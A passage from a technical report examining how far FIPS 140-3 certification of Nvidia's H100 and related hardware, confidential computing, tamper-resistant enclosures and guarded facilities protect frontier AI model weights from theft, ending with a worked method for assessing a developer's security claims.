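The most detailed independent account of the H100's confidential mode is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 paper by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University. Nvidia documents little of how the mode works and keeps most of the firmware closed, so they had to reconstruct the design by tracing the communication between Nvidia's software and the GPU and comparing it with the company's patents and white papers.

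An administrator of the host server can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory over the PCIe connection when the GPU is in its ordinary mode. Confidential mode blocks most of this access, but the operator has to turn it on, and the change takes effect only when the GPU resets. Owning a certified H100 is therefore no evidence that a developer uses confidential mode.

The GPU can't provide this protection alone. It needs a confidential virtual machine running on a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a temporary key, so the host's operating system and administrators should see only ciphertext.

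1. The GPU's security processors start one after another, and each stage checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it.
2. Nvidia's driver inside the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU agree on a master secret, from which they derive separate keys for each kind of communication.
3. The GPU closes off most of its control registers to the host, along with a part of its memory called the compute protected region.
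4. Software in the virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation report. If the report is good, the user can allow the GPU to start work.
5. The virtual machine encrypts the weights with one of the shared keys and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary host memory that both sides can reach.
6. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks and decrypts it, and stores the readable weights in the protected region, where the arithmetic units use them.

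The GPU needs the bounce buffer because it cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly. The encryption matters because the PCIe connection is exposed to anyone who controls the host. Gu and colleagues note that earlier researchers had shown that an eavesdropper on memory and PCIe connections could reconstruct a neural network.

#### The processors and their keys

Three small processors on the H100 manage the confidential mode. The Foundation Security Processor checks and launches the firmware. The GPU System Processor agrees on the master secret and handles management commands from the driver. The third, SEC2, receives signed or encrypted commands and wipes memory that a program no longer needs. Separate copy engines with their own AES circuits move large amounts of data.

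Nvidia's accounts differ on which processor handles attestation and the switch to confidential mode. In a 2023 talk, the company attributed both to the Foundation Security Processor, while its patents attribute both to SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. It would matter, though, if Nvidia had drawn the certified boundary around only one of them.

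Some relevant parts may also be outside the GPU package, so a boundary around the package alone would leave them out. A separate Microchip controller, on boards that have one, checks the first processor's firmware. A memory chip attached to the GPU can store the setting for confidential mode.

On an H100, the driver and GPU derive 44 keys from the master secret. Six protect communication with the GPU System Processor, six protect communication with SEC2, and 32 belong to the copy engines, which use separate keys for each direction of transfer and for ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel. A FIPS 140-3 policy lists session keys like these if the module handles them. Such keys encrypt the weights as they cross the PCIe connection, but they do not protect the readable copy after a copy engine has decrypted the weights.

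#### How the GPU proves what it is

Nvidia burns a unique identity key into the silicon of each H100 during manufacture. The GPU derives a second key, the attestation key, from a secret in the chip and measurements of its firmware, and uses it to sign its reports. A chain of certificates connects the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false one.

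The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier compares these hashes with reference values from one Nvidia service and uses another to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. A match means that a genuine GPU is running firmware Nvidia approves, but not that a FIPS laboratory tested that firmware. The customer has to trust Nvidia for both the device's identity and the list of acceptable values.

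### What to look for in the security policy

This design suggests several checks to make on the policy for certificate 5446.

- The block diagram should show whether the high-bandwidth memory is inside the boundary. If only a security processor is inside, the certificate doesn't cover the place where the weights are readable.
- The table of secrets should show whether the module holds the copy engines' session keys. If it lists only keys for checking firmware and signing reports, the laboratory tested the GPU's start-up and identity but not the encryption of data on its way in.
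- The list of services should show whether bulk decryption into GPU memory is an approved service.
- The rules for the approved mode should show whether the operator also has to turn on confidential mode. The two modes have different purposes, and a GPU could be in one without the other.
- The firmware versions should match those on the developer's GPUs.

The last check may need repeating often, because Nvidia usually ships the GPU System Processor's firmware with its driver. An administrator who updates the driver may also replace validated firmware with a version the laboratory never tested. The attestation report identifies the driver and firmware versions, so the developer can use it to show an assessor what each GPU is running.

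### GPU memory and links on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Gu and colleagues confirm that the weights are in plaintext in the H100's memory even in confidential mode. Access control protects the weights there. The host can't read the protected region, and a copy engine encrypts anything it moves from that region to unprotected memory.

The packaging also provides some physical protection. GPU memory sits in the same package as the processor die, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues treat this attack as outside the threat model because it is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That is a reasonable judgement about most thieves, but not a test result. If the certified boundary follows the package, the laboratory will have examined its covering for opacity and tamper evidence, and the certificate would offer some assurance about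 physical protection that confidential computing does not promise.

In Hopper's eight-GPU confidential mode, the NVLink traffic between GPUs is unencrypted. An attacker who could tap those connections inside the server might see whatever the GPUs exchange, including parts of the weights if the software sends them over NVLink. Link encryption in Blackwell, the next generation, is meant to prevent this.

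Nvidia has announced that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, will support confidential computing across a full rack of 72 GPUs. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs more GPUs than one confidential virtual machine can have on the older systems. Protecting a full rack together would remove that obstacle, but the weights would still be readable inside each GPU.

### What independent researchers have checked

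Gu and colleagues tested Nvidia's claims on a server with eight H100s. Their system did not yet support confidential computing across several GPUs, so they assigned one GPU to each virtual machine. The results are therefore evidence about a single H100, not about the groups of GPUs that serve a frontier model.

One experiment measured how well the GPU blocks access to its control registers. The researchers wrote a program that acted as a hostile host and read all 16 MB of the register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned non-zero values. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did, while 99.78% returned zero. This supports Nvidia's claim that the GPU blocks most access. However, 1,042 fields still returned values, and the researchers want Nvidia to explain what those fields do.

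They also identified six paths by which data or commands travel between the virtual machine and the GPU, and looked for information that a hostile host could see or change.

| Path | What Gu and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Management commands | Contents encrypted, but most of the accompanying metadata readable; an attacker might repeat, reorder or drop commands |
| Transfers through the GPU System Processor | Contents encrypted, but timing could reveal the size of larger transfers |
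| Reports of memory faults | Contents encrypted; the host can see when a new fault occurs, which carries little risk |
| Memory shared between CPU and GPU | Main data structures protected, but some of SEC2's command queues exposed |
| Wiping of freed memory | Commands signed but readable, and the signal that wiping has finished unprotected |
| CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on GPUs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

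Most of these findings concern information about the work rather than the data itself, and none provides a way to copy the weights. The researchers reported the problems to Nvidia before publishing, and they conclude that Nvidia has secured most bulk transfers. The exposed signal that wiping is complete still deserves attention, because an attacker who could falsify it might interfere with the removal of old data from GPU memory.

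The independent evidence is weakest for CUDA transfers, and this is the most important gap for a developer because model weights normally take that path. Gu and colleagues watched the CUDA software obtain keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, but they could not see how it used them. They call their account of how the weights cross to the GPU, encrypted and then decrypted in the protected region, reasoned speculation. It agrees with Nvidia's description and is probably correct. A FIPS 140-3 laboratory with access to Nvidia's documentation could fill part of the gap if these transfers were within the scope of its tests.

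### Physical attacks on the host

The H100's protection also depends on the virtual machine that controls it, which holds the weights before the GPU does. According to Gu and colleagues, compromising that machine in any way effectively undermines the GPU's protection. They cite 12 studies of flaws in AMD's and Intel's versions of the technology. Operators have to install firmware and microcode updates promptly to close such flaws.

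Several attacks from 2025 are harder to fix with an update because they target the wires between the CPU and its memory. In TEE.fail, which academic researchers published in October 2025, the attacker fits a small circuit board between a memory module and the server's motherboard and records the encrypted traffic. The CPU always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so repeated patterns reveal information about the data. The researchers used those patterns to recover secret keys, including keys for signing attestation reports. Two other attacks from the same autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, used similar devices on an older type of memory.

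An attacker with a stolen signing key can forge an attestation report that makes an unprotected machine appear protected. A key service that releases the developer's data key only after attestation could accept the forgery and send the key to the attacker. TEE.fail also showed that an attacker could use stolen keys to run AI workloads without the GPU protection the customer expected.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. This is consistent with their documentation, but customers may expect more from the phrase "confidential computing". Gu and colleagues, for instance, describe an adversary who may have physical access to the host and be able to access its memory. A developer that relies on this technology should state whether it expects protection from a technician who can open a running server, or only from administrators and intruders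 who work through software.

The H100's certificate can't resolve this objection, wherever its boundary is drawn, because the CPU and the host's memory modules are not part of the GPU. The developer needs separate evidence of who can enter the data centre and handle its servers. The developer can also make forged reports less useful by limiting the key service to requests from machines the developer has registered, on a network that outsiders can't reach.

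### How long the validation took

Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, and the certificate followed more than four years later. The public lists show where much of that time went.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 February 2024 | The H100 joins the implementation-under-test list |
| 16 September 2025 or later | The H100 is still on that list |
| 25 July 2026 | The H100 is in process, with the government reviewers handling comments |
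| 28 July 2026 | Date of certificate 5445 |
| 29 July 2026 | Thales announces the validation of its Luna T7, certificate 5450 |
| 5 August 2026 | Date of certificates 5461 and 5464 |

The second row comes from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, which lists the H100 alongside a module added on 16 September 2025. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* gives the dates of certificates 5445, 5461 and 5464. Intelligence Community News' *Thales TCT’s post quantum HSM achieves FIPS 140 3 Level 3* gives the Thales date, and ExecutiveBiz gives the certificate number. If the CMVP numbers its certificates in date order, it issued 5446 on 28 or 29 July 2026. NIST's certificate page has the exact date.

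On that estimate, the H100 took about 29 months from its first listing to its certificate. It spent almost 19 of those months, at least, on the implementation-under-test list, so most of the delay probably came before the government had a report to review.

Because of the delay, many developers had newer GPUs by the time the H100 received its certificate. Nvidia had announced Blackwell in March 2024, within weeks of the H100's first listing. A developer that trains on Blackwell and keeps some H100s for smaller jobs could truthfully advertise "FIPS 140-3 validated GPUs" while its most valuable weights are on hardware the certificate does not cover.

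### Vera and Blackwell

Nvidia has at least one other module in the validation process. According to sec-certs, the "NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module" appeared on the modules-in-process list on 21 August 2026. It was waiting for a reviewer by 25 August, entered review on 16 September and was still in review on 6 November. Under the definitions in NIST's *Modules In Process List*, this means the government had begun examining the module, but it had no certificate.

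Vera is Nvidia's CPU for the Rubin generation. "PSC" may refer to a security controller within it, but the entry has no description or Level. Even a successful validation would apply only to this module, not to the Rubin GPUs that work beside the CPU. A developer could use it to support a claim about weights on Rubin only if the module's security policy showed that the module protects those weights or their keys.

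These public records show no Blackwell certificate. The H100 was the only Nvidia product displayed on the July list of modules in process, and NIST's *IUT List* (2026) displayed no Nvidia module on 28 November. Both lists are incomplete, with 14 undisplayed entries in July and one in November, and a Blackwell module could have entered the process between those dates. An assessor who hears that Blackwell is validated should ask for the certificate number.

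The H100's certificate can't substitute for a Blackwell certificate. Gu and colleagues found evidence in Nvidia's driver that Blackwell can start its GPU System Processor through SEC2 instead of the Foundation Security Processor. Nvidia has apparently moved security functions between processors from one generation to the next, so a laboratory would have to examine the new arrangement even if the boundary and the product's description stayed much the same.

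## Whether a Level 3 or 4 boundary could enclose AI accelerators

A vendor could in principle draw a cryptographic boundary around GPUs and have a laboratory test the whole assembly. The weights would then be inside a certified module even while the model runs. FIPS 140-3 doesn't limit a module's size, and the HSM behind AWS's key service uses an entire appliance chassis as its boundary. The H100's certificate is at Level 2, which doesn't require erasure after a break-in, so a Level 3 or 4 version would probably need much stronger physical protection.

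GPUs are harder to enclose than HSMs because they use more power and exchange more data. An expansion card powered only through its slot can use at most 75 watts, while one Blackwell GPU can use 1,200. The table compares three possible enclosures, using Nvidia's October 2025 Blackwell datasheet.

| | One GPU package | Server with eight GPUs | Rack with 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPU from a GB200 system | HGX B200 | GB200 NVL72 |
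| Maximum power of the GPUs | 1.2 kW | 8 kW | 86.4 kW |
| GPU memory | 186 GB | 1.4 TB | 13.5 TB |
| Total memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 62 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s, across the boundary | 14.4 TB/s, inside | 130 TB/s, inside |

The server and rack power figures are the maximum for one GPU multiplied by the number of GPUs. CPUs, network switches and other parts would add to them.

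### One GPU package

The smallest enclosure would be the chip package, which contains the processor die and the GPU memory beside it. An attacker would need specialised equipment, such as a focused ion beam, to alter the circuits, and breaking into one package would yield only part of a large model. Stealing the 1 TB model from the earlier examples would require breaking into at least six packages with 186 GB of memory each.

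Everything the GPUs exchange would cross the boundary, so the module would have to encrypt it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for tamper-protected AI chips, estimates that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic with AES would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all its PCIe traffic about 0.5%. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but Nvidia also reports minimal slowdown during steady inference in its own tests of confidential mode on the newer HGX B300. The overhead of encrypting the links therefore looks manageable.

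Heat is a bigger problem. The protective cover could go between the chip and its cooling plate, where it would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. Or it could enclose the plate too, but then the coolant pipes would have to pass through it. Repair would be simple, because the operator could replace the whole package.

A boundary around the GPU package would exclude the host's CPU and memory and the circuits that power the GPU. An attacker could use those circuits to inject faults, so at Level 4 the vendor would have to protect a 208-billion-transistor processor against fault injection.

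### One server

A server enclosure could hold eight GPUs, the links between them, the CPUs and the host memory. It would enclose the wires that TEE.fail tapped, which neither a package enclosure nor confidential computing does. The 1 TB model would fit in the server's 1.4 TB of GPU memory, so its layers would not need to exchange data with another server. But a thief who got through this one enclosure could obtain the entire model.

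Network cables carrying requests, answers and encrypted weight files would cross the boundary, as would power and cooling. If fans cool the accelerators, the casing needs ventilation openings. *Technical Options* suggests filling them with metallised foam that blocks any straight path for a probe, and using radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, a closed loop could carry heat to an exchanger at the boundary, so no outside coolant would enter the protected space.

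Level 3 looks achievable at this size because the tamper sensors would only have to monitor the covers and doors of a strong case. Level 4 is much harder because the sensors would also have to protect the places where pipes and cables enter.

### One rack

A rack enclosure would keep all 130 TB/s of NVLink traffic inside. If each GPU also sent data to the wider network at 400 gigabits per second, the rate Nvidia assumes for a related four-GPU system, 72 GPUs would send 3.6 TB/s across the boundary. The module would therefore have to encrypt about one thirty-sixth as much traffic as 72 separate packages exchanging data over NVLink.

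*Technical Options* says larger enclosures would probably be quicker to design and deploy, because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. A vendor could also build one to the standard dimensions of a server rack. But the liquid cooling would have to remove more than 86 kW of heat through the boundary, and a successful break-in would expose 13.5 TB of GPU memory, enough for 13 copies of the 1 TB model.

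Technicians also need to open racks for maintenance. At Level 3, the operator could shut down the rack, let it erase its secrets and reload the model after the repair. At Level 4, opening the enclosure could mean cutting through a sensing mesh and resin that nobody can reseal on site, so the vendor might have to replace the whole rack.

### Repairs and false alarms

The more GPUs an enclosure contains, the more often one of them will fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each GPU has a 5% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, and that each enclosure gives one false alarm every ten years. These assumptions show how the problems of GPU failures and false alarms depend on the enclosure's size.

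| Enclosure | Chance of at least one GPU failure in a year | False alarms per year among 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Package | 5% | 1,000 |
| Server | 34% | 125 |
| Rack | 98% | 14 |

Over four years, a sealed rack would lose about 14 of its 72 GPUs. The vendor could include spares and let the rack keep running after several failures, as solid-state drives do with worn-out memory. According to *Technical Options*, working around failures is easier in an NVL72, where GPUs connect through central switches, than in a grid such as Google's, where one failed processor can disrupt the routes between others.

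False alarms would affect about the same number of GPUs each year at all three sizes, because a rack alarm wipes 72 GPUs at once. But a training run that uses all 10,000 GPUs and stops whenever one drops out would stop almost three times a day with package enclosures, but about once a month with rack enclosures. Each time, the developer would have to reload a checkpoint and repeat the work since it was saved.

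Permanently disabling the hardware would make a false alarm much more expensive. *Technical Options* describes disabling a chip by discharging large capacitors through it, activating thousands or millions of one-time switches, or igniting a small amount of reactive material on its surface. These methods are meant to stop someone from using a chip after tampering with it. If the only goal is to keep the weights secret, erasing them is enough, although the operator must also make sure that nobody returns an attacked GPU to service without inspecting it.

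### Erasing GPU memory

Tamper response would have to erase the weights before an attacker could read them, and the amount of data doesn't rule this out. An H100 has 80 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, so overwriting all of it at full speed would take about 24 milliseconds. A rack of Blackwell GPUs would take about as long, because the GPUs would all overwrite their own memory at the same time.

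Running the rack's GPUs at 86.4 kW for 24 milliseconds also takes only about 2 kilojoules, far less than a phone battery stores. But the backup supply would have to deliver that energy that quickly, and keep the cooling and control circuits working until the job is done.

Overwriting is unreliable mainly because it needs a powered, working GPU. Firmware must interrupt the running program and send the commands, and the memory controllers must carry them out. An attacker who cuts the power or crashes the GPU first could stop the overwrite, and could then chill the memory to keep the weights readable for longer. The rack also contains up to 17 TB of slower CPU memory, which may hold another copy of the weights.

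A better approach would be to encrypt everything in GPU memory and erase only the key.

| | Overwriting the memory | Erasing the memory's key |
|---|---|---|
| Data to erase on an H100 | 80 GB | 32 bytes |
| Time | About 24 milliseconds | Almost none |
| Parts that must still work | GPU, memory controllers and their power supply | A small circuit with a battery |
| Cost in normal use | None | Encryption of all memory traffic |
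| What an attacker might still find | Any part not yet overwritten | Readable data left in the processor's caches |

*Technical Options* estimates that encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would take about 11% of its computing power. The same method gives about 12% for a Blackwell GPU. Dedicated AES circuits could reduce this, but designers would have to add them years before the chip went on sale.

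The encryption mode also matters. AES-GCM needs a new number, called a nonce, for each encryption with the same key, and an attacker may be able to exploit even one repeated nonce. A GPU training a model constantly overwrites the same memory, so it would have to create and store a very large number of nonces. A simpler mode without nonces could produce the repeated patterns that TEE.fail exploited in CPU memory.

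Erasing the weights' encryption key fits the existing rules well, because tamper response only has to erase unprotected secrets, as AMD notes. The encrypted weights could stay in memory. But if the weights counted as secrets, a Level 4 vendor would have to agree with the CMVP on how Level 4's wider erasure rule applied to terabytes of ciphertext.

### If the vendor declared the weights to be secrets

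Even inside the boundary, the rules for keys would apply to the weights only if the vendor declared them critical security parameters (CSPs). The weights don't fit the usual definition of a CSP, because leaking them would not compromise the module. The vendor could argue that guarding the weights is one of the module's security functions, but the laboratory and the CMVP would have to accept that argument.

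If they did, the weights could enter a Level 3 module only in encrypted form or through a trusted channel. The module would have to protect any checkpoint it exported in the same way, so an administrator could not just copy the readable file. The security policy would list where the weights were stored and how to erase them, and a break-in would trigger their erasure.

Training would make these rules harder to apply. The vendor would also have to decide whether gradients and running averages were secrets, because they reveal information about the weights. Researchers who study a model's internal calculations need to export some of its intermediate values, which might conflict with that decision.

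Even a perfect enclosure would have to let the model's answers out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) warns that a thief could use these outputs to train an imitation of the model or reverse-engineer it. It also describes composition attacks, in which a compromised host extracts data by combining operations that are harmless individually. An authorised user could also misuse a permitted service, for example by running a program that hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers.

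FIPS 140-3 does not require a module to limit how much output a customer receives. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose a physical cap on the data leaving the machines that hold weights. At 250 kilobits per second, copying a 1 TB model would take about a year. At four bytes per token, the same connection could carry nearly 8,000 tokens per second, which might be enough for an internal research system but not for a popular chatbot. The draft standard leaves the actual limit to be calibrated to the model's size and the threat.

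### Firmware and the programs that use the weights

A certificate covers specific hardware and firmware versions, and a rack contains 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs, network devices and power controllers, many with their own firmware. Updating any part inside the boundary could require new testing. The vendor could ask to exclude components that can't affect security, but this would be hard to justify for a GPU or CPU with access to readable weights.

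NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* explains that one certificate can sometimes cover several hardware modules if their differences meet defined conditions. This might help a vendor sell similar racks without validating each one from scratch, but frequent firmware changes would still be a problem. The H100 spent an estimated 29 months in validation. A developer that needed to fix a serious flaw could not wait that long, and might have to choose between secure firmware and validated firmware.

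The developer's own code for training or running a model creates another difficulty, because it needs access to the weights and engineers change it often. If the code were part of the module, every change could affect the validation. If it were outside, the module would need a way to stop it from copying the weights.

One solution would be to allow only a small set of tested operations inside the enclosure. The *SL5 Standard* similarly requires developers to test and sign all code before it runs on machines that hold weights, and it bans interactive programming on those machines. Such restrictions could make a stable inference service easier to certify, but they would slow down researchers who try new training methods every day.

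### Proposals for tamper-resistant AI chips

The most developed proposals come from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. FlexHEG is mainly meant to let owners of AI chips prove how they use them, for instance under an international agreement, without revealing confidential data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure that contains one or more AI chips, all their memory and a separate "guarantee processor" that checks the data and instructions going in and out. When the enclosure detects tampering, it erases the secrets on the AI chips and the guarantee processor, and it can also permanently disable the AI chips.

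The same enclosure could protect weights from theft, although the expected attacker is different. In flexHEG, the owner may want to defeat the enclosure and can work on it in private for months. A developer protecting its own weights mainly worries about thieves and dishonest employees, who usually have less time and risk being caught. An enclosure that an owner could defeat might therefore still be useful in a guarded data centre.

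*flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposed an early version of flexHEG in which instructions must pass through a compliance processor before the accelerator can run them. In a later talk, the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) said flexHEG must be trustworthy to the chip's owner and must never become a tool for covert surveillance. He divided the design into six smaller problems and said not all of them had been completely solved.

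TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware, is working on a commercial version. In a recruitment post, jonathan h claims that the company's product prevents "nanometer modifications" to AI chips and stops attackers from stealing weights. The post gives no test results, so an assessor should ask for an independent report before relying on the claim.

### What the prototypes have detected

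*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021) tests a way to protect a whole computer without wrapping it in mesh. Two antennas inside a metal case are used to measure how radio waves travel between them. The system records a reference measurement when the case is secure and raises an alarm if later measurements differ too much. After an authorised repair, the operator can close the case and record a new reference, which is not possible with a broken mesh.

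In tests, a robot pushed needles through holes in the lids of two enclosures. In an empty metal box, the system detected needles 0.1 mm thick once they were 16 mm inside. Over ten days in a running server, where fans and temperature changes disturbed the signal, it reliably detected needles 1 mm thick at a depth of 40 mm.

In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues continued this work with a desktop computer, inserting a 0.3 mm needle to a depth of 20 mm at 250 positions. They set the alarm threshold at the largest difference measured without tampering, so those measurements could not produce false alarms.

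| Radio signal | Insertions missed |
|---|---|
| 7 GHz of bandwidth | 0% |
| 20 MHz of bandwidth, fixed reflector setting | 77.2% |
| 20 MHz of bandwidth, 50 random reflector settings | 36% to 70%, depending on the setting |

The wide signal worked best, but it may interfere with other radio users and break spectrum rules. A panel of reflectors inside the case improves detection with a narrow signal by changing how the radio waves bounce. The reflectors also address a weakness in the original design, which is that a determined attacker might copy or simulate the computer, work out the expected signal and transmit a false one. If the system keeps changing the reflectors unpredictably, the attacker no longer knows which signal to imitate.

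These results are promising for a server-sized enclosure but don't establish that one would work for AI accelerators. The server in the 2021 tests was an older model with two CPUs and 4 GB of memory. A liquid-cooled GPU server has pumps, moving coolant and much larger temperature changes. Ten days is also too short to show that an enclosure would go ten years without a false alarm. In both studies, the equipment that measured the radio signals was outside the case, but in a finished product it would need to be protected inside.

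Götte and Scheuermann built a different kind of prototype, the inertial HSM, which spins its sensing mesh at high speed. An attacker has to stop the mesh to get past it, and accelerometers detect the braking. They designed it to make secure devices cheaper to produce in small numbers. A rotating mesh around a rack would be a large piece of machinery, so the design seems better suited to small devices, perhaps including the one that holds the memory keys.

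### How strong an enclosure can be

*Technical Options* counted four devices with a Level 4 rating on sale in 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. It found no public break of these devices, but judged that state attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also treats protection against state-level attackers as an open challenge.

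*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) notes that an attacker with physical access might use focused ion beams or laser microscopes to extract identity keys stored permanently in a chip. *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security* calls tamper resistance "a largely unsolved problem" and estimates that a laboratory with a few million dollars' worth of equipment could recover keys from almost any permanent memory. Once the laboratory knew where a particular chip stored its keys, repeating the attack would cost about $10,000.

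That estimate doesn't apply directly to a key in battery-powered memory, which disappears when the alarm goes off. It is more relevant to the key a GPU uses to prove its identity. An attacker could buy a GPU of the same model, study it without time pressure and then attack a stolen one. With the stolen GPU's identity key, they could forge attestation reports, as they could with the signing keys that TEE.fail recovered. The developer could reduce this risk by revoking the identity of any GPU that goes missing.

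### A new standard or a guarded building

The case for a new standard is that FIPS 140-3 was written for modules that protect keys and leaves open many questions about modules that protect weights. A separate profile could make the weights the protected asset and require tests of GPU memory erasure, encrypted links and limits on output. It could also set a maximum false-alarm rate and a procedure for urgent firmware updates. *Technical Options* suggests, more narrowly, that a certification process similar to FIPS 140-3 could cover the guarantee processor.

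The draft *SL5 Standard* is the closest thing to such a profile. The SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group Thiergart co-leads, wrote it for RAND's highest security level. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft requires tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds readable data, including in its compute cores, and lists erasure as a possible response to tampering. It leaves the choice of mechanism to a risk assessment, so a laboratory could not yet use it to test an enclosure.

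The draft specifies FIPS 140-3 Level 3 only for the devices that encrypt network traffic between buildings, and requires two from different suppliers in series. It doesn't require accelerators to be validated at any level. Even for the network devices, Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether Level 3 is enough against these attackers or whether developers need equipment the NSA has approved for classified information.

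The alternative is to protect the building instead of sealing each machine. The draft bases its rules on the US standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Machines that store model weights would be kept in windowless, shielded areas with interlocking doors, intrusion sensors and no wireless devices. Two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times, and the racks would also have radio shielding. Technicians could still repair GPUs and update firmware without triggering an erasure or waiting for a new certificate.

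A guarded building also has weaknesses that an enclosure could reduce. Guards may have five minutes to respond to an alarm, while a GPU could erase its memory in 24 milliseconds. The people most able to steal weights may be those allowed inside. Thiergart and colleagues question whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help, and whether a company can meaningfully approve its own facility.

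Network connections need separate protection in either case. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes treating a whole cluster as the protected space and tapping every wire that carries information out. The taps record hashes of the traffic so that an auditor can check it later, while a gateway removes hidden signals in the timing or format of messages. The system is designed to verify international agreements. It could help a developer investigate a theft, but it would not recover the weights.

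Guarded buildings fit the timeline better for now. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it warns that new security features in accelerators take years to develop. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to work on hardware and facility security together, which makes sense given their different timescales. Developers can improve their buildings and network limits while chip makers add memory encryption and fast key erasure to future GPUs. A Level 3 server looks like a realistic later step, but a sealed Level 4 rack would first need convincing solutions for cooling, repair and false alarms.

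## How to assess a developer's claim of FIPS 140-3 protection

A developer might publish the statement, "Our weights are encrypted with AES-256, the keys are held in Level 3 HSMs, and we serve on FIPS-validated GPUs." Each part could be true, and together they suggest that certified cryptography protects the weights all the way from storage to the GPU. Each part concerns a different component, so an assessor should test them separately and then ask what happens to the weights between storage and the GPU.

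In this example, the developer stores 40 copies of its 1 TB main model and runs it on 1,000 servers with eight Blackwell GPUs each. Another 250 servers, with eight H100s each, run a smaller model. The developer and the test results are invented, but the products and certificates are real.

### "Our weights are encrypted with AES-256"

A claim of FIPS 140-3 protection does not by itself show which copies of the weights the developer has encrypted, who can decrypt them, or whether a validated module encrypts them. The assessor should ask for an inventory of every copy, including those for evaluation, fine-tuning and backup. For each copy, the developer should name the module that encrypts it, give the module's certificate number, and list the people and machines that can decrypt it.

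To test how much the encryption achieves, the assessor can try to open each copy of the weights from an account that can read the storage system but has no permission to use the keys. In the example, 37 copies come back as ciphertext. The other three, which belong to a fine-tuning team, open normally because the storage service decrypts them for anyone allowed to read the folder.

An assessor also needs to check the inventory, and can ask for the results of the developer's latest search for unapproved copies. RAND recommends that developers either block such copies or regularly search their networks for them.

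This evidence supports a finding that AES-256 encrypts all 40 known copies in storage, and that 37 of them stay unreadable without separate permission to use the key. It doesn't support the developer's unqualified wording, because the copies on the 1,000 running servers are readable.

### "The keys are held in Level 3 HSMs"

In a developer's claim, "keys" covers both the wrapping key, which stays in the HSM, and the data key, which doesn't. "Level 3" could refer to a historical FIPS 140-2 certificate. The assessor needs the certificate number, the firmware version and mode of each device, proof that the wrapping key is non-exportable, and the list of accounts that can use the HSM to unwrap a data key.

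The example developer has four nShield 5s cards, all running firmware 13.4.5 in the approved mode, which matches certificate 5329. The assessor then runs three tests, using a dummy file with its own data key so that a mistake can't expose the real weights.

1. An administrator tries to export the wrapping key. The HSM refuses.
2. A tester copies a serving machine's credentials to an ordinary laptop on the internal network and requests the data key. The key service returns it.
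3. A tester loads the dummy file on a serving machine, waits an hour and searches the machine's memory for the data key. It is still there.

The first result supports a strong finding that validated Level 3 hardware holds the wrapping key and that even an administrator could not export it. The other two results show that the developer can't extend this finding to the data key. The key service checks credentials but not the machine that presents them, and the loading program fails to delete the key after use, though neither fault contradicts the HSM's certificate.

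### "We serve on FIPS-validated GPUs"

For the GPU part of the claim, the assessor should ask for the certificate number, a count of GPUs by type, and a list of which AI models run on which GPUs. The developer cites certificate 5446, which covers the H100 at Level 2. The same sentence mentions "Level 3" earlier, so a reader might assume that Level 3 applies to the GPUs too.

Only 2,000 of the developer's 10,000 GPUs are H100s. Their attestation reports show that 180 of the 250 servers run the firmware in the security policy, while the other 70 have a newer driver. The phrase "FIPS-validated GPUs" is therefore accurate for 1,440 GPUs, or about 14% of the fleet, and none of them runs the main model. The developer has no certificate number for its Blackwell GPUs.

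Checking every server makes more sense than checking a sample, because software can collect attestation reports automatically and a thief may need only one server that fails. If 59 randomly chosen servers all pass, the assessor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the fleet would fail. In a fleet of 1,250, that could still leave up to 62 failing servers.

The assessor can conclude only that the developer has shown no FIPS 140-3 validation for the GPUs that run the main model. The finding for the smaller model depends on whether the boundary in the H100's security policy includes GPU memory and whether the developer has turned on confidential mode.

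### Which attacks a certificate helps against

The table assumes that the developer uses validated modules correctly for storage, network encryption and keys.

| Attack | Does module certification help? | Other evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen drive | Yes | Proof that the key is not stored with the drive |
| Intercepted transfer | Yes | Settings showing that every route is encrypted, including internal ones |
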